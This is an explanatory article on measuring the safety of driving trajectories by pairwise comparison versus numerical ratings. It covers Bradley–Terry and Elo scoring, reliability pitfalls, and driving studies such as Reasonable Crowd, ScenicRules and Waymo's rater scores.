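Suppose 15 of 20 raters call drive A safer than drive B, 15 call B safer than C, and 15 call C safer than A. Each drive wins 20 of its 40 comparisons, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although the raters actually split 15 to 5 each time. Reversing all three results would leave the scores unchanged, because each drive would still win 20 comparisons.

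The raters needn't have been careless. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk say that circles usually arise because items differ in more than one respect, and different respects dominate in different comparisons. For example, three drives might rank like this, with 1 as the safest:

| | Distance from pedestrian | Speed | Lane position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

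Drive A is better than drive B on distance and speed, B is better than drive C on distance and lane position, and C is better than A on speed and lane position. A rater who always picks the drive that is better in more respects will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though they apply the same rule each time.

The model allows for a few circular answers as ordinary noise. To check for more than that, Bradley compares the model's predictions with the actual counts. For the three 15–5 results, the usual chi-square statistic is 15, and chance would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For the earlier results of 15, 16 and 17, the statistic is only about 0.6. Bradley found that the model usually fitted his data on food and consumer products well. When it didn't, one or more items often had some feature that the others lacked. Similarly, a drive that crosses the centre line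 might cause a poor fit if the other drives in the set keep to their lane. A researcher who finds a poor fit could ask separate questions about distance, speed and lane position, which would produce several scores instead of one.

### Ties and strength of preference

Raters may want to call two drives equally safe. The simplest treatment counts a tie as half a win for each drive. If 10 raters choose A, 4 choose B and 6 call it a tie, A has 13 wins to B's 7, and the gap between their scores is ln(13/7) = 0.62.

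The statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1970 to treat a tie as a third possible answer. Butler and Whelan give his formula, in which the three probabilities are in the proportions

A wins : B wins : tie = e^a : e^b : ν√(e^a × e^b)

The extra number ν measures how readily raters declare ties. Ties are most likely when the scores are equal, and among raters who do choose, the ordinary Bradley–Terry odds apply. The gap in the example is then ln (10/4) = 0.92, about 1.5 times the gap from counting ties as half-wins. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend making raters choose, because ties complicate the model. In safety studies, this can make a trivial difference look like a real one. If raters who would have declared a tie simply guess, their choices should split about evenly and leave the gap near zero, but if most of them settle on the same trivial difference, the fit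 will show a gap.

Raters could also say how strongly they prefer one drive. Bıyık lists these "scaled comparisons" among the forms of feedback a robot can learn from. One way to collect them is to put a slider between the two videos. The rater moves it further towards A the more clearly A seems better. If all 20 raters favour A but barely move the slider, the researcher has reason to think the gap is small. Twenty plain votes for A would not show this.

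The slider also brings back part of the problem with ratings. Rater offset still cancels, because the middle of the slider means "no difference" to everyone. But one rater may move the slider 80% of the way for a difference that another marks at 40%, so the first rater's answer counts twice as much. Dividing each rater's answers by their typical movement corrects for this only if the raters saw similar pairs.

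### Choosing pairs as the answers arrive

Sixteen clips make 120 pairs and 100 clips make 4,950, so asking about every pair is often impractical. Researchers also don't know at the start which pairs are close in safety. In Bıyık's method, the robot selects the question that should be most informative, given the answers so far. A simpler method borrowed from chess tournaments can provide some of the same benefit.

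*ProSkill* (Mazzamuto, Di Mauro and colleagues, 2026) used such a method to score 1,135 video clips of people assembling furniture and toys, repairing bicycles and pitching tents. None of the clips showed surgery or driving, and raters judged skill, not safety. The method would work the same way with a question about safety.

For most of the 71 actions, such as cleaning a bicycle chain, the researchers ranked 16 clips in six rounds. They paired the clips as in a Swiss tournament, where nobody is eliminated and each player meets a new opponent with a similar score. With eight matches a round, they compared 48 pairs, or 40% of those possible. Pairing by score finds the close pairs needed to fit the scores, but it can also make those scores look more reliable than they are.

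Five online workers judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner. If agreement was low, three more workers judged the pair, and if there was still no agreement, it counted as a draw. Workers had to pass a test on pairs with known answers, and the researchers mixed more of these pairs in with the real ones to catch careless workers. The 551 workers made 16,372 comparisons. That figure must count individual answers, because 71 actions with 16 clips each give only about 8,500 possible pairs.

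A majority vote protects against a single bad answer. If each worker is right 75% of the time, the majority of five is right about 90% of the time. But a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote then count as the same win, which discards information the Bradley–Terry model uses to measure the gap between two clips' scores. Average agreement in the five collections of clips was between 0.67 and 0.72. If that is the share of workers who sided with the winner, many of the wins were narrow.

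After each round, Mazzamuto and colleagues updated the scores with the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. All clips started at zero. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected result is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and its new rating is

R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. An upset moves the ratings more than an expected result does. If K is 32, A is rated 50 and B is rated −50, A's expected result is 0.64. A win raises A's rating by 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points to 61.5, and a loss lowers it by 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points to 29.5. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

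Elo calculates the expected result with the Bradley–Terry formula, in different units. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 points, so the gap of ln 3 from the first example becomes 191 points. Elo processes one result at a time, so the order of the results matters. When A and B both start at zero, A ends on −1.5 and B on 1.5 if A wins the first match and B wins the second. A Bradley–Terry fit would give them equal scores. Giving recent results more weight makes sense for chess players, whose form changes, but a recorded clip stays the same. Researchers could use Elo to choose the pairs and then fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers at the end.

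Elo gaps are also hard to interpret after only six rounds. With K = 32, a clip that won all six matches against equally rated opponents would rise from zero to 96, but its predicted chance of beating a clip still on zero would be only 63%. The order of the clips is more trustworthy than the distances between them. That order had largely settled by the sixth round in three of the five collections but was still shifting in the other two.

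Workers may also have favoured the first clip in each pair because of its position on the screen. In two collections, the first clip won more often than the second. Mazzamuto and colleagues suggest that this may reflect differences in skill, but skill could produce the pattern only if the better clip tended to come first. Butler and Whelan describe a version of the Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for position bias, and researchers can also reduce the bias by showing each pair in both orders.

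Workers could not sensibly compare someone cleaning a chain with someone pitching a tent, so *ProSkill* ranks each action separately. It then converts the scores to percentiles to put them on a common scale. The best chain-cleaning clip and the best tent clip therefore get the same percentile, even if one shows an expert and the other shows the most skilled of 16 beginners.

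## When are comparisons more reliable than ratings, and when are they not?

Comparisons and ratings can both produce a score for every item, so researchers can test them directly. They ask one group of people to compare items and another to rate the same items, then see which group does better. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven such experiments for *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned to compare or rate.

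None of the tasks concerned safety. In five of them, participants estimated something with a known answer: the share of a box that a circle filled, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, a person's age in a photograph, the distance between two American cities, or the frequency of a piano note. In the other two, they rated advertising taglines or the relevance of image search results. Participants in the comparison groups saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value.

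To measure both groups the same way, Shah and colleagues converted the ratings into choices. If someone estimated that one pair of cities was 300 miles apart and the next pair 500, that counted as choosing the second pair as the farther apart. The taglines and search results have no right answer, so "error" for those tasks means how often participants' choices disagreed with one another.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
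| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

People who compared items made fewer errors and finished sooner than people who rated them in all seven tasks. The gain in accuracy ranged from 2 percentage points for taglines to 29 for distances. Rater offset, a person's tendency to rate everything higher or lower than others do, can't explain the gain because it doesn't change the order of that person's ratings.

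Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by privately scoring both and reporting the higher score. If they did, the group that compared items and the group that rated them would make about the same number of errors. A researcher can turn ratings into an order but can't turn an order into ratings. As *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out, this makes ratings at least as good as comparisons only if the same errors affect both kinds of answer.

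### How much less noise is enough

A comparison may contain less error than a rating, but it also contains less information. Shah and colleagues therefore checked whether comparisons were still more accurate when they pooled several people's answers into scores. For three of the tasks, they repeatedly drew five people at random from each group. They fitted a simple averaging model to the ratings and Thurstone's Case V to the comparisons, put all the scores on a scale from −1 to 1, and measured the average squared distance from the true values.

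Comparisons had a much lower error than ratings for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat lower error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Ratings had the lower error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but that difference is tiny compared with the variation from one draw of five people to another. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks. For distances, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.547 for comparisons and only 0.085 for ratings.

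Shah and colleagues also analysed the problem mathematically. Suppose researchers collect n answers about d items. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the noise in a rating and σ_o the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison. With the best method of analysis, the worst-case average squared error is dσ_c²/n for ratings. For comparisons it lies between

0.0008κ × dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n

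where κ depends on how far apart the items can be and is never more than 0.25. Both errors shrink in proportion as answers come in, so collecting more data doesn't change which format wins. That depends on the noise. But the bounds are too loose to settle most real cases. They guarantee a win for comparisons only if ratings are at least nine times as noisy, and a win for ratings only if comparisons are at least 70 times as noisy. The practical advice in the paper is to run a small pilot on items with known answers and measure the noise in each format.

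Thurstone's model gives a sharper rule when the items are close together. If the two impressions in a comparison are equally noisy, the comparison's noise variance is 2(1 − r)σ_c², where r is again the correlation between their errors. Recording only the direction of a small difference, and not its size, multiplies the variance of the estimate by π/2. On the other hand, every comparison tells the researcher about two items, which halves it. With many items and equal numbers of answers, comparisons give more precise scores if

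(π/4) × 2(1 − r)σ_c² < σ_c²

For a fixed number of answers, this holds when r is above 0.36. But a rater has to watch two clips to make one comparison, so for a fixed number of clips watched, r has to be above 0.68. Comparisons are therefore worth the extra viewing if the errors in a rater's impressions of the two clips are mostly shared.

### Subtracting each rater's mean

Part of that shared error is rater offset. Researchers can also remove it from ratings by subtracting each rater's mean from that rater's scores, provided each rater has scored many randomly chosen clips.

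Subtracting each rater's mean can reverse the result. In the earlier example, the variance of the scores splits into 4 from differences between trajectories, 2 from differences between raters and 2 left over. A raw rating has an error variance of 4, half of which comes from the rater's offset, which affects both of their impressions equally. That makes r 0.5, so comparisons have an error variance about 21% smaller than the same number of raw ratings. After the researcher subtracts the means, each rating has an error variance of only 2, none of it shared. Comparisons now have an error variance about 57% larger than the ratings, even though the raters' impressions haven't changed. If a study finds that comparisons are better than raw ratings, the advantage may therefore exist only because the researchers didn't adjust the ratings.

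An experiment by Molan and colleagues suggests how large offsets can be in judgements of danger. Twenty-one people watched a four-legged robot fetch a screwdriver, walk towards them and drop it about a metre away. They rated the danger after each of two trials, one with the robot walking at 0.5 metres per second and one at 2. The average rating was 2.37 for the fast robot and 2.09 for the slow one, a difference of 0.28, while the ratings at each speed had a standard deviation of more than 1.

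Because everyone had rated both speeds, the researchers could look at the change within each person, which had a standard error of only about 0.11. If two separate groups of 21 had each rated one speed, with the same spread of ratings, the standard error would have been about 0.34 and the difference would have been too small to detect. The participants gave ordinary ratings and never had to choose between the two trials, but the small difference was detectable because the same people rated both.

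Subtracting each rater's mean works badly when raters score only a few items, because the mean then depends heavily on which clips the rater got. With the variances above, the mean's error variance is about 6/k for k clips. For 20 clips that is 0.3, far below the offset variance of 2. For three clips it is 2, so the correction adds about as much error as it removes. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote the programme chair of a large machine-learning conference who tried normalising reviewers' scores in 2012 and found it "significantly harmful". They blame small samples and the simple form of such corrections. Adding or subtracting a single amount can't align two reviewers' scores if, for example, one reviewer's 0.2 might be equivalent to the other's 0.1 but the first reviewer's 0.3 to the other's 0.9.

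### What uncorrected ratings still contain

Wang and Shah prove that researchers who can't correct ratings still lose information if they throw away the numbers and keep only each rater's order, as many people who work with crowdsourced ratings think they should. This holds even in the least promising case, where two raters each score one of two items and nothing is known about how either rater uses the scale.

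They assume only that chance decides who rates what and that each rater would give the better item a higher score than the worse one. Order alone is useless here, because no rater has seen both items, so a method based on order can only guess and will be right half the time. Always choosing the item with the higher score isn't reliably better, because one rater may be so much more lenient that the leniency decides every result. Wang and Shah's method usually chooses the item with the higher score, but does so more often when the gap between the scores is large. If the gap is g, one version of the rule chooses the higher-scored item with probability

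½ × (1 + g/(1 + g))

In the earlier example, the lenient rater would give trajectories X and Y scores of 8 and 6, and the other rater would give them 5 and 3. If the lenient rater scores X and the other rater scores Y, X gets 8 and Y gets 3. With X ahead by 5 points, the rule picks X 92% of the time. If the raters swap, X gets 5 and Y gets 6. With Y wrongly ahead by 1 point, the rule picks X 25% of the time. Averaged over the two assignments, the rule is right 58% of the time.

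The rule works because differences in leniency and quality add up when the more lenient rater gets the better item and offset each other when that rater gets the worse one. The higher rating is therefore more likely to belong to the better item when the gap between the two ratings is larger, whatever scales the raters use. But the gain can be tiny. If the two raters differ by 30 points instead of 3, the rule is right only about 50.1% of the time.

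The proof shows that ratings contain more information than the ranking they imply, but it doesn't show that ratings are better than comparisons made by people who have seen both items. Wang and Shah say their assumptions suit careful work such as reviewing papers. They accept that in quick online tasks, people's scores may not match how they would rank the items, and that ranking is often easier and faster.

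### Essays that examiners both marked and compared

Scoring by pairwise comparison, which education researchers call *comparative judgement*, has had its longest trial in careful marking by trained people. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. In one study, 17 examiners had each marked all 150 essays. In another, 16 examiners had compared random pairs, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into scores.

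To judge the results on equal terms, Benton and Gallacher checked how well each set of scores matched the candidates' English coursework results and their overall marks in English literature. "Scaled" below means that they subtracted each examiner's mean and divided by that examiner's standard deviation.

| Method | Examiner time per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
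| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mark, raw | 7 min | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, scaled | 7 min | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks, scaled | 14 min | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Comparisons of random pairs | 23.5 min | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Choices rebuilt from marks | 94 min | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Mean of all 17 marks | 119 min | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Comparisons did clearly better than a single raw mark, which is how exam boards usually score essays. Scaling the single marks closed about a third of the gap on coursework and half on literature. Two scaled marks per essay did at least as well as comparisons and took much less time. A comparison took only 3.5 minutes, or 1.75 minutes per essay, which is about four times as fast as marking an essay once, but each essay needed 13 comparisons.

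The rebuilt choices test whether comparing produces better judgements. For every pair that an examiner had compared, Benton and Gallacher treated whichever essay a marker had given the higher mark as that marker's choice. Scores from these rebuilt choices did about as well as scores from the real ones, so the examiners seem to have judged no better when comparing two essays than when marking one at a time. The mean of all 17 marks did better than either. Having a few more markers explains some of this, but the main reason is probably that the rebuilt choices ignore how far apart the two marks were.

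Only the examiners who compared had marked this exam paper before, which if anything should have favoured comparing. The marking time is a rough estimate from a questionnaire. Each correlation is based on only about 120 candidates, so differences of two or three hundredths could be chance.

Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Shah and colleagues, whose participants judged better when they compared. The most likely explanation is the difference Wang and Shah describe. Examiners have training, a mark scheme and several minutes per essay, so their marks are already consistent with the order they would choose. Someone paid 20 cents to guess the distance between two cities has no training, no marking guide and little time, so their numbers are less likely to be consistent.

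### Why reliability figures don't settle the question

Comparative judgement has a reputation for high reliability, sometimes above 0.9. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, note that researchers commonly use two different estimates. For *split-halves reliability*, they divide the raters into two groups, fit scores to each group's answers and correlate the two sets. *Scale separation reliability* needs only one set of scores and is the share of their variance that isn't error:

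(variance of scores − average squared standard error) / variance of scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 1, the reliability is 0.75. Like any figure for pooled scores, it rises with the number of answers. Researchers who pooled 49 comparative-judgement assessments found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Since each comparison covers two items, 100 video clips would need 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90.

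Some studies report high reliability with far fewer comparisons because they choose pairs adaptively, matching items that have similar scores so far. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can greatly inflate scale separation reliability. They got values above 0.8 from random data.

An example with four clips shows how this can happen. Suppose raters toss coins instead of watching the clips, and in the first round A beats B and C beats D. An adaptive procedure then pairs A with C and B with D. However many more coins the raters toss, A and C will finish about level, and so will B and D. But no later comparison tests the gap between the two new pairs, so it rests on the first two coin tosses, and the formula counts it as real variation. With random pairing, raters would soon compare A with B and D, A would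 lose about half the time, and the gap would close.

The same thing seems to have happened with the real essays. When a separate group of 18 examiners compared them in adaptively chosen pairs, the reported reliability was 0.97, against 0.72 for the random pairs. Yet the adaptive scores matched the candidates' other results less well, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.58. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, a later, sympathetic account of the method, accepts that the adaptive pairing caused a problem. The Swiss-style pairing that Mazzamuto and colleagues used for their skill videos carries the same risk. A researcher can check for it by collecting extra comparisons of random pairs and testing whether the scores predict them.

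Setting a kappa from comparisons beside an intraclass correlation (ICC) from ratings is just as misleading. In the variance example, the ratings have an ICC of 0.5 for absolute agreement and 0.67 for consistency. If two of those raters compare random pairs of the same trajectories, with normally distributed errors and the same impressions they used for their ratings, they will pick the same trajectory about 73% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.46. The 0.67 and the 0.46 describe the same raters with the same errors, but a reader who saw them together would think rating was the more reliable format.

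Kappa also depends on which pairs the researcher picks. For the same raters, it would be about 0.15 if the trajectories in every pair were one point apart, and about 0.91 if they were four points apart. The ICC similarly falls when the trajectories in the set are all much alike. Kappa also describes single answers, whereas a published ICC may describe an average over several raters, and a scale separation reliability describes scores built from many comparisons. To compare the formats fairly, researchers have to measure both in the same way, either by converting ratings into choices about the same pairs, as Shah and colleagues did, or by checking both sets of final scores against an outside measure, as Benton and Gallacher did.

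### Ratings and choices about risk

Two recent studies compared people's numerical ratings of danger or risk with their choices. In one, Molan and colleagues had 104 people watch three videos of robots, rate each on a new 12-question scale of perceived danger, and then rank the videos from least to most dangerous. The new scale predicted these rankings better than an older three-question scale that asks how anxious, agitated and surprised people feel (511 against 607 on a measure of fit where lower is better). It also predicted the order better when another 124 people ranked the robots by safety instead (600 against 732).

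So a rating built from a dozen specific questions can reflect much of the order people would choose. But this was an easy test, because the researchers had picked three videos that covered a wide range of danger, and people ranked them just after rating them. The study was also designed to compare two scales, so it can't show whether ratings or rankings are more reliable, or whether either tracked the real danger.

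The other study concerns harmful content rather than physical danger. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a program that screens images, users' requests and AI assistants' replies, and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. They then showed five people 600 pairs of items and asked which item in each pair was riskier, allowing "equal" as an answer. They took the most common answer for each pair as the human verdict.

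| Gap between the two risk scores | People chose the higher-scored item | People called it equal | People chose the lower-scored item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5 | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The match for the closest pairs was only 34.4%, lower than a coin toss would give, because verdicts of "equal" count as misses. When people did see a difference, they agreed with the program 55% of the time, barely better than chance. For pairs at least 15 points apart, they nearly always saw a difference and mostly agreed with the program about its direction. A study could therefore report almost any level of agreement between choices and scores by selecting pairs with small or large gaps.

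In the same paper, five people sorted another 600 items into five levels of risk, and their most common answer matched the level in the original dataset 52.5% of the time. The gap between this and the 96.6% for comparisons doesn't show that people are better at comparing, because the two tasks used different items, and matching one of five levels is harder than picking the riskier of two items whose scores are 50 points apart.

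## What have studies of driving found?

Much of the evidence about comparing drives comes from Reasonable Crowd, a set of votes that Helou and colleagues published in 2021. In it, 65 people cast 40,560 votes on 1,682 pairs of simulated drives, or about 24 votes per pair. They chose the drive they thought was more reasonable, which was not necessarily the one they thought was safer.

### How the crowd voted

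Helou and colleagues built 92 traffic scenes on two simulated maps, one urban and one suburban, and generated 576 different drives through them. They made some scenes by hand and picked others from a simulator's output, looking for scenes where a car couldn't follow every driving rule at once. Raters always compared two drives through the same scene, so the pedestrians and traffic were identical, but no comparison linked one scene's scores to another's.

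The scenes were simple. The weather was always sunny, and there were no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Other road users never reacted to the car, so an oncoming driver wouldn't brake even if the car was on the wrong side of the road.

Raters were Mechanical Turk workers with more than 3,000 approved tasks, an approval rating of at least 97% and, by their own account, more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America. They also had to pass a test on pairs that were easy to compare. But the videos came from an old version of a driving simulator, and it was sometimes unclear whether the car had hit anything. Helou and colleagues say that this made the votes less reliable, and that speed is hard to judge from a simulation. Both problems would matter more in a study of safety.

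Agreement on a pair was measured as the winning margin divided by the number of votes. A 12–12 split scores 0, an 18–6 split scores 0.5 and a unanimous vote scores 1.

| Agreement score | Share who chose the more popular drive | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 180 | 11% |
| Above 0.2, to 0.4 | 60–70% | 146 | 9% |
| Above 0.4, to 0.6 | 70–80% | 325 | 19% |
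| Above 0.6, to 0.8 | 80–90% | 268 | 16% |
| Above 0.8, to 1 | 90–100% | 763 | 45% |

These bands give a rough kappa. If a pair's agreement score is *a*, two randomly chosen voters on that pair agree with a probability of about (1 + a²)/2. Chance agreement is ½, so kappa is about a². Taking the midpoint of each band and averaging over all the pairs gives a kappa of about 0.5, and using the edges of the bands gives a range of 0.38 to 0.64. Kappa would have been higher if Helou and colleagues had not deliberately included difficult pairs.

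The lower bands are hard to interpret because some pairs had only 14 votes. If 14 raters voted by coin toss, they would split 10–4 or more unevenly about 18% of the time. A 10–4 vote falls in the third band, so raters may have had no common view on some pairs in that band and the two below it. Coin tosses would almost never put a pair in the top band.

### Ranking drives with a rulebook

Helou and colleagues collected the votes to test ways of specifying how a self-driving car should behave. One was a *rulebook*, a set of driving rules with an order of priority. Each rule has a formula for calculating a drive's violation score, which is 0 if the drive follows the rule and rises with the severity of the violation. For example, the score for driving on the wrong side of the road rises with how far over the car goes and how long it stays there.

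To compare two drives, a computer finds the highest-priority rule that each one breaks. It ranks the drive that breaks the lower-priority of these two rules as better. If both rules are the same, the drive with the smaller violation score ranks higher. The computer ignores all other breaches, so a drive in which the car hits another car ranks below one in which it speeds, leaves its lane and passes too close to several vehicles without hitting anything.

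Experts ranked 14 rules without seeing the votes. They left some rules unranked against each other, such as keeping clear of vehicles on the left and on the right, so the rulebook couldn't rank the two trajectories in 118 of the pairs. For these pairs, Helou and colleagues used a small decision tree trained on the votes.

Helou and colleagues compared the rulebook with models trained entirely on the votes. These models received only the differences between the two drives' 14 violation scores. A logistic regression multiplies each difference by a weight and adds the results, while a random forest picks the drive favored by most of its many decision trees, which makes its choices hard to explain. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and counted the drive that this model scored higher as the right answer. They tested the trained models only on scenes left out of training.

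| Agreement among raters | Rulebook with decision tree | Logistic regression | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 57.4% | 54.3% | 60.9% |
| Above 0.2, to 0.4 | 66.2% | 65.3% | 65.2% |
| Above 0.4, to 0.6 | 72.4% | 70.6% | 75.7% |
| Above 0.6, to 0.8 | 75.4% | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| Above 0.8, to 1 | 86.8% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| All pairs | 78.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% |

The overall differences are small, and each figure has a margin of error of 2 to 3 percentage points. The rulebook did nearly as well as the logistic regression, even though its order of priorities was not based on the votes.

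The median rater matched the right answers 84.1% of the time. A good model could beat most of the raters, because the Bradley–Terry scores combine their votes and average out individual mistakes, but none of these models did. The random forest did worse than 61% of the raters it was compared with, and the rulebook did worse than 76%.

The top band, where at least nine in ten raters chose the same drive, gives the clearest evidence about what the rulebook gets wrong. The rulebook with its decision tree got 13% of these pairs wrong, or about 100. Noise in the votes can't explain many of these errors, so the rules or their order must differ from what people were judging.

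### Where the crowd and the models disagreed

In one pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one drive and a vehicle in the other. Of 34 raters, 29 chose the drive that hit the vehicle. The rulebook made the same choice, because its highest-priority rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The logistic regression and the random forest both chose the drive that hit the pedestrian.

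The random forest was the most accurate model in the study, so accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to which model to trust. About 14% of the pairs involved a collision, but training weighted errors on those pairs no more heavily than errors about lane position. Helou and colleagues suggest that weighting collisions more heavily might help. Five raters also chose the drive that hit the pedestrian. Some may not have noticed the collision, since the videos didn't always show collisions clearly.

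In another pair, one car passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, and the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook puts staying on the correct side above keeping clear of other vehicles, so it ranked the first car higher, but all 14 raters chose the second. In a strict order of priorities, the slightest breach of a higher rule outweighs the worst breach of a lower one. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches of a higher rule that fall below some threshold, which researchers could learn from votes.

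A third pair resembles the two passes by the van. Both cars came close to a pedestrian in the road, and one was going much faster. The clearance rule requires more room at higher speeds, but under its formula the slower car's violation was still worse. Of 34 raters, 33 preferred the slower car. Helou and colleagues concluded that the required distance should probably rise more steeply with speed.

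Votes are useful for finding faults like these in a rule, but less useful for deciding how safe the alternatives are. For example, the 14 raters who accepted the car slightly over the line may have trusted it to get back in time.

### How ScenicRules uses the votes

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) used the same votes to check a newer rulebook in *ScenicRules*. This benchmark runs driving software through simulated scenes and scores the results on 19 rules covering safety, road layout, progress and comfort.

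Ordering 19 rules one by one would be impractical, so Chang and colleagues sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. The top group contains rules that directly affect people's safety. Rules about keeping to the road layout rank next, followed by rules that make driving safer but aren't critical. By this order, the slow pass by the van ranks above the wide one, because the wide pass breaks a road-layout rule by crossing the centre line. The slow pass at worst breaks a lower-ranked rule by leaving too little room for the pedestrian.

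This rulebook matched the crowd on 80.9% of pairs without any training on the votes. The margin of error is about 2 points, so its score isn't clearly different from that of the older rulebook or the random forest. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to variation between people. But the older rulebook also made errors on pairs where people almost all agreed, which suggests that this variation is only part of the explanation.

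Chang and colleagues then used the votes to improve the rulebook. Adjusting thresholds, such as how close counts as too close, raised accuracy to 81.8%. Choosing a separate order of priorities for each scene raised it to 86.0%, which they take as confirmation that people's priorities depend on the situation. That is plausible, but the gain may overstate how much they do. With the safety-critical group fixed at the top, the other four groups used in this test can be ordered in 24 ways, and each scene has only about 18 pairs on average. Unless the researchers checked each order on votes they hadn't used to pick it, picking the best of 24 would raise accuracy somewhat even if people applied the same priorities in every scene.

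In one of these scenes, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The standard rulebook favoured swerving or changing lanes to leave them more room, but most raters wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that raters blamed the pedestrians for the lack of space. If so, the votes partly reflect who was at fault, even though pedestrians who are at fault can still get hurt.

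Results also depend on exactly how a rule is defined. "Stay on the correct side", for example, could reasonably apply to the whole car or only to its centre. Chang and colleagues normally require the whole car to be on the correct side of the road. When they checked only the position of its centre, the rulebook's choice changed on 69 pairs and accuracy fell by 2 points.

ScenicRules' *Evaluation against Human Preferences*, the online guide to the code, inaccurately describes what the raters judged. Helou and colleagues asked them only about reasonableness, but the guide says they voted on which trajectory was "safer or more 'reasonable'" and treats the rulebook's choice as a prediction of which is safer. Someone who relied on the guide could easily report the 80.9% figure as agreement about safety.

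### A survey with overhead animations

The survey by Pohl and colleagues is far smaller, with seven pairs of trajectories and 21 people. It tested a simpler rule-based ranking that puts avoiding collisions and walkways first, then ending near the destination, then taking a short route. People chose the preferable trajectory in each pair, but the paper doesn't give the exact wording of the question.

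| Pair | Difference between the trajectories | Votes that matched the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One hits a vehicle | 21 of 21 |
| 2 | One drives over a walkway | 21 of 21 |
| 3 | One takes a longer route | 19 of 21 |
| 4 | One stops short of the destination | 15 of 21 |
| 5 | Both stop short, one farther away | 15 of 21 |
| 6 | One hits a pedestrian | 20 of 21 |
| 7 | One hits a cyclist | 13 of 20 |

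Across the four pairs with a collision or a walkway, 90% of votes matched the ranking, compared with 78% across the other three. But agreement was lowest on the collision with the cyclist. Pohl and colleagues think the seven people who chose the trajectory with the collision more likely missed the cyclist in the simplified animation than accepted the collision. Votes can't reflect a danger that raters didn't see, which was also a problem with the unclear collisions in Reasonable Crowd.

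The survey also can't show that people put safety ahead of reaching the destination. No pair made people choose between the two, so the ranking matched the same 124 of 146 votes when Pohl and colleagues swapped these priorities. The survey gives better evidence that people would accept a longer route to stay safe. In pairs 2 and 6, the safer trajectory was longer, and it received 41 of 42 votes.

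The ranking did not take speed into account. The method moves the car step by step across a grid, without modelling speed or braking, and treats other road users as stationary. If it were applied to the two passes by the van, it would use each car's path but not its speed, which was 40 km/h in one pass and 15 km/h in the other.

### Waymo's scores out of 10

For Waymo's dataset, Xu and colleagues judge a driving program by the ratings out of 10 that their raters gave to three trajectories for the same moment. Developers often measure how far a program's planned path is from the one the car actually took, but Xu and colleagues point out that several different paths may be acceptable.

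The three trajectories were meant to include a very good one, a plausible one and a poorer one, and at least one had to score above 6. Raters could use a full 20-second scene with camera images, a map and labelled road users, which is much more than raters in the other two studies saw.

Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, which describes a public competition, explains how these ratings are used to give a program a *Rater Feedback Score*. The program plans a path for the next five seconds, and a computer finds the closest of the three rated trajectories. The planned path receives that trajectory's rating if their positions after three and five seconds are close enough, both lengthwise and sideways. The permitted distance depends on speed, and is half as large below 1.4 metres per second as it is at 11 metres per second and above.

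For a path outside the permitted distance, let *s* be the rating of the closest trajectory and *d* the error as a multiple of the permitted distance, in whichever direction is worse. The score is

s × 0.1^(d − 1)

with a minimum of 4. If the closest trajectory has a rating of 10, a path that misses by 1.2 times the permitted distance scores 6.3, and one that misses by 1.4 times or more scores 4.

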